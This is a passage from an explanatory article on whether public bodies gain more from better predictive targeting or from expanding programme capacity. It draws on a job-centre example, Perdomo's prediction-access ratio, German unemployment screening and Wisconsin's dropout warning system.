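| **Field evidence** | In use across the United States since 1994; the Kentucky experiment measured the effect of referral, not of ranking by risk | Swiss caseworkers ignored the recommendations, so their value remains untested; the refugee gains are simulated | None from these cases; the Swiss and Flemish results are simulated, and so is the bus study's tree | A 19% rise in medicine consumption in Sierra Leone for a whole system, of which decision-focused training was probably a small part; live gains for shops on a delivery platform |

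## When capacity is worth more than better targeting

The system in Sierra Leone could only divide the stock the country already had. Many public bodies can also buy more of what they hand out, but the money they spend on better predictions leaves less for this. Suppose the job centre gives its places to the people at the highest risk of staying unemployed.

| Places | Extra jobs, highest risk first | Extra jobs, largest effect first |
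|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 20 |
| 200 | 25 | 32 |
| 300 | 37 | 37 |

With 100 places, switching to the effect ranking adds 15 jobs, while keeping the risk score and doubling the places adds 20. If a place costs \$1,000, the extra places cost \$100,000 a year, or \$5,000 per additional job. Better targeting therefore costs less per additional job if it costs less than \$75,000 a year.

Each improvement also reduces the value of the other. A centre with 200 places gains only 7 jobs from better targeting, and one with 300 places gains none.

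### What a better prediction is worth

Perdomo (2024), in *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making*, turns this comparison into a formula. A public body can treat a share $K$ of the population. Treatment effects follow a bell curve with average $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and the recorded characteristics explain a share $\gamma^2$ of their variance, so $\gamma$ is the correlation between predicted and true effects. If the body treats the people with the largest predicted effects and $K$ is below one half, the average gain across the whole population is

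$$V = \underbrace{K\mu}_{\text{lottery}} + \underbrace{\gamma\,\sigma\,\phi(z)}_{\text{targeting}},$$

where $z$ is the point on a standard bell curve that cuts off the top share $K$, and $\phi(z)$ is the height of the curve there. The **prediction-access ratio** divides the gain from slightly more access by the gain from a slightly better prediction:

$$\frac{\partial V/\partial K}{\partial V/\partial \gamma} = \frac{\mu + \gamma\sigma z}{\sigma\,\phi(z)} \approx \frac{1}{K}\Big(\gamma + \frac{\mu}{\sigma z}\Big).$$

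The approximation holds when places are scarce. The $1/K$ appears because a new place gives one more person the full effect of the treatment, while a better prediction only improves the choice of who gets the few existing places.

Suppose a city has 10,000 job seekers, the average effect is 9 points with a standard deviation of 8, and the prediction has $\gamma = 0.2$, which means it explains 4% of the variance.

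| Places now | Extra jobs from 100 more places | Extra jobs from doubling γ to 0.4 | Extra places worth as much as the better prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12.5 | 4.3 | 34 |
| 500 | 11.6 | 16.5 | 143 |
| 3,000 | 9.8 | 55.6 | 573 |

At \$1,000 a place, the better prediction is worth \$34,000 a year to the smallest programme and \$573,000 to the largest. So a small programme should usually expand first, while a large one has more reason to improve its predictions. Perdomo concludes that in this model access and prediction should grow together, with $K$ roughly proportional to $\gamma$ and the ratio depending on costs.

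Perdomo also studies a treatment that either works completely for a person or does nothing. The ratio then rises even faster as places become scarcer. The advice in this case is simpler, which is to add places until there are about as many as there are people who benefit before improving predictions, unless places cost vastly more than better predictions.

These results apply to treatments that help most people. If a treatment harms many people, as an invasive medical test might, predictions are also valuable for identifying whom not to treat. Perdomo also assumes that the planner knows the costs and that the effects follow the model.

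The last assumption fails at the job centre. The effects there average 8.75 points, with a standard deviation of about 8 and a correlation with risk of 0.47. For 100 places, the formula gives a gain of about 14 jobs from ranking by risk and 19 from ranking by effect, so better targeting would add 5 or 6 jobs instead of 15. In the bell-curve model, any ranking that is positively correlated with the effect puts people with above-average gains at the top, but the job centre's risk ranking puts group A at the top, whose members gain less than average.

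### Finding the people who are worst off

Some organisations mainly want to reach the people in greatest need. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo, 2025) measures a system by the share of the worst-off group that it screens, and treats screening anyone else as harmless. The system predicts the outcome itself, such as months out of work, and $R^2$ is the share of the outcome's variance that the prediction explains.

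Suppose the worst-off group is 15% of the population, an agency can screen 10% of the population, and its predictions have an $R^2$ of 0.15. If outcomes and predictions follow bell curves, the screening reaches 23% of the group. Raising $R^2$ to 0.25 would reach 29%, while screening 20% of the population with the original predictions would reach 40%.

More generally, an extra point of capacity finds at least as many additional people as an extra point of $R^2$ if the prediction is moderately good ($R^2$ between 0.15 and 0.85), the worst-off group is between 3% and 50% of the population, and the body cannot screen more people than the group contains. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues call prediction a "first and last-mile effort" because improving it can be worth more than adding capacity at either extreme. The first improvements bring quick gains because the number of people found depends on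 the correlation, which is the square root of $R^2$. Explaining just 1% of the variance already gives a correlation of 0.1. The last mile is when the prediction is nearly perfect and the body can screen exactly as many people as it is looking for.

They checked this on German administrative records of 274,515 job seekers. They trained a model on unemployment spells that began in 2010 and 2011 and tested it on spells from 2015. The model explained 15% of the variance in how long people stayed unemployed, which is typical for such systems. About 15% of spells lasted more than a year, the German definition of long-term unemployment.

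Screening the 10% of job seekers with the longest predicted spells found 28% of the long-term unemployed, and screening 25% found 56%. To find three quarters, the employment service would have to screen about 40%. The long-term unemployed make up 15% of job seekers, so screening 10% would find at most two thirds of them even with perfect predictions.

Screening does become less efficient as capacity grows. At 10% capacity, the service interviews 2.4 people for each long-term unemployed person it finds. Going from 10% to 40% takes more than four interviews for each additional person found. The study also covers only finding people, so it doesn't show whether the money would do more good if spent on helping those already found.

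Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues also tried a decision tree small enough to fit on a sheet of paper. The share of the worst-off it found was only 1–8% lower, depending on capacity. An agency could make up this loss by screening somewhat more people.

### Choosing schools instead of students

In *Allocation Requires Prediction Only if Inequality Is Low*, Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2024) ask whether an institution needs predictions about individuals to allocate help. It could instead rank units, such as schools or neighbourhoods, by statistics it already has, and let local staff hand out the help. In their basic model, the treatment raises everyone's welfare by the same amount, except that people who are already well off gain less. Individual predictions cost money, which leaves less for treatment.

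Suppose 30% of all students are well off and any help they get is wasted. The body treats everyone in the neediest schools until the money runs out.

| Share of well-off students in each school | Budget covers | Share of the budget wasted |
|---|---|---|
| 30% everywhere | A tenth of all students | 30% |
| Spread evenly from 0% to 60% | A tenth of all students | 3% |
| Spread evenly from 0% to 60% | Half of all students | 15% |

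Even perfect individual predictions can pay off only if they cost less than the share in the last column. When schools differ greatly, the neediest ones have hardly any well-off students, so predictions can remove little waste. A larger budget also reaches less needy schools, where choosing individuals matters more. If local staff can leave out the best-off students themselves, there is less waste for predictions to remove.

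Shirali and colleagues illustrated this with census data on household income in American school districts. They assumed that predictions would take up 20% of the budget and that staff could exclude the best-off 30% in each district. Choosing districts did better than choosing individuals around Los Angeles and in New York State, but worse in Utah, where inequality between districts was about a quarter of New York's. These results depend heavily on the 20% assumption, because free, perfect predictions could never do worse than choosing districts.

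### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin ran a system that used more than 40 characteristics to estimate each middle-school student's chance of graduating from high school on time. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) evaluated the system on about 215,000 students.

The scores sorted students well. About 97% of students labelled low risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of those at moderate risk and under 70% of those at high risk. The ranking worked less well across racial groups. Among students whose actual graduation rate was 80%, White students had scores of around 0.35 and other students around 0.6, so a school that followed the scores would have helped White students first.

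Perdomo and colleagues tested whether the warnings helped by comparing students just on either side of the cut-offs between labels, who should be nearly identical otherwise. They estimated that a high-risk label instead of a moderate-risk one raised the graduation rate by 4.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −2 to 11.6, so the data are consistent with no effect and with quite a large one. Liu and colleagues note that schools got no prescriptive guidance on how to act on the scores, and that nobody systematically recorded what help students received, so it is hard to know what the estimate measures.

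Perdomo and colleagues then trained two new models, one with all the characteristics and one with only facts about schools and districts, such as class size, average test scores and local income. Each picked the 11% of students at highest risk, the same share the state labelled high risk. Of the students the full model chose, 61% graduated on time, compared with 68% of those the school-level model chose.

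They argue that the difference does not matter. If help raises anyone's chance of graduating by 5 points, it helps a student with a 61% chance as much as one with a 68% chance, and is wasted only on students who would almost certainly graduate anyway. On this assumption, the two models would produce the same number of additional graduates.

By the standard of the German study, however, the full model is better. About 10% of all students fail to graduate on time, and the full model finds roughly 43% of them, compared with 35% for the school-level model. To find as many with the school-level model, the state would have to help at least 13.4% of students instead of 11%, or some 1,600 more in each grade. The state could weigh the cost of this fairly modest expansion against the cost of collecting data on individuals.

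The school-level model misses struggling students in good schools. A tenth of all students were outside its high-risk group even though the full model estimated their chance of graduating at below 90%. But choosing schools allows for help that can't be given to one student alone, such as smaller classes. Five of Wisconsin's more than 500 high schools account for a tenth of its dropouts. Perdomo and colleagues attribute their result to the state's strong segregation and warn against applying it to places like New York City.

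### When better targeting is the better buy

Ludwig and colleagues argue that a better ranking can instead be worth more than an additional place, because public bodies rank people badly to begin with. Software can also serve more people at little extra cost, whereas a programme often gets worse as it grows and hires less committed staff. In their main example, a new risk tool for judges in New York City would keep about 1,000 people a year out of jail before trial and save about \$34.5 million, even if judges achieved only a quarter of the possible improvement.

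This conflicts less with Perdomo's results than it seems, because Perdomo's models cover only goods, whereas detention harms the person detained. Sparing low-risk defendants from jail also saves money, but choosing better among people who want a course does so only if the centre cuts places.

The argument about running costs does apply to the job centre. Suppose a trial and a model cost \$200,000 up front and \$10,000 a year to maintain, and the better targeting adds 15 jobs a year. Each added job costs \$14,000 in the first year, compared with \$5,000 through additional places. Averaged over four years, the cost falls to \$4,000 per job. If caseworkers follow the recommendations only half of the time, better targeting takes more than seven years to become cheaper than adding places, and by then the model will probably need new data.

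*The Hidden Cost of Waiting for Accurate Predictions* (Shirali et al., 2025) shows in a simple model that waiting to collect more data can also leave a planner less able to improve welfare, even though the individual predictions become more accurate.

*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) gives some support to risk scores. It reports a trial of 4,752 child-protection referrals in Northampton County that randomised whether supervisors saw a risk score. Seeing the score led to more foster placements and services for the children at highest risk, with little change for the others, and it reduced later reports of maltreatment. Since few children got less help, the improvement probably came partly from additional help, so the trial cannot separate the value of the prediction from that of the capacity.

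Often the people who decide on targeting cannot choose to add capacity instead. A job centre's manager can change who gets the places, but a ministry or parliament usually sets how many there are. Even when the money is available, there may not be enough trained teachers. For a manager who cannot add places, the value of better targeting depends only on what it costs and how many jobs it adds.

Whether capacity is worth more than better targeting also varies by programme. *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of eviction prevention in which choosing individuals clearly beat choosing neighbourhoods. The paper recommends that planners use their own data to estimate how much each possible investment would raise welfare, then move money towards whichever adds the most per dollar until the returns per dollar are equal.

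Most of the evidence for expanding capacity comes from predictions of need. The German study counts how many people in need are found, and the Wisconsin argument assumes that help works equally well for nearly everyone at risk. Rules based on treatment effects differ in two ways, with opposite implications for the value of capacity. The job centre already knows each group's risk exactly, so a more accurate risk score would add nothing, and all 15 additional jobs come from predicting the effect of help instead. An organisation that has only used risk scores may therefore gain more from its first reasonable estimate of effects than these studies imply.

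But effects are much harder to learn than risks. Perdomo assumes that the planner has enough records to estimate everything that can be predicted from the recorded characteristics, so the planner can improve targeting only by recording more characteristics. That is realistic for a state predicting graduation from hundreds of thousands of files, but not for a job centre with a trial of 400 people. The job centre would have to pay for a larger trial before it could rank the groups reliably, whereas it can put another 100 people on the course this year.
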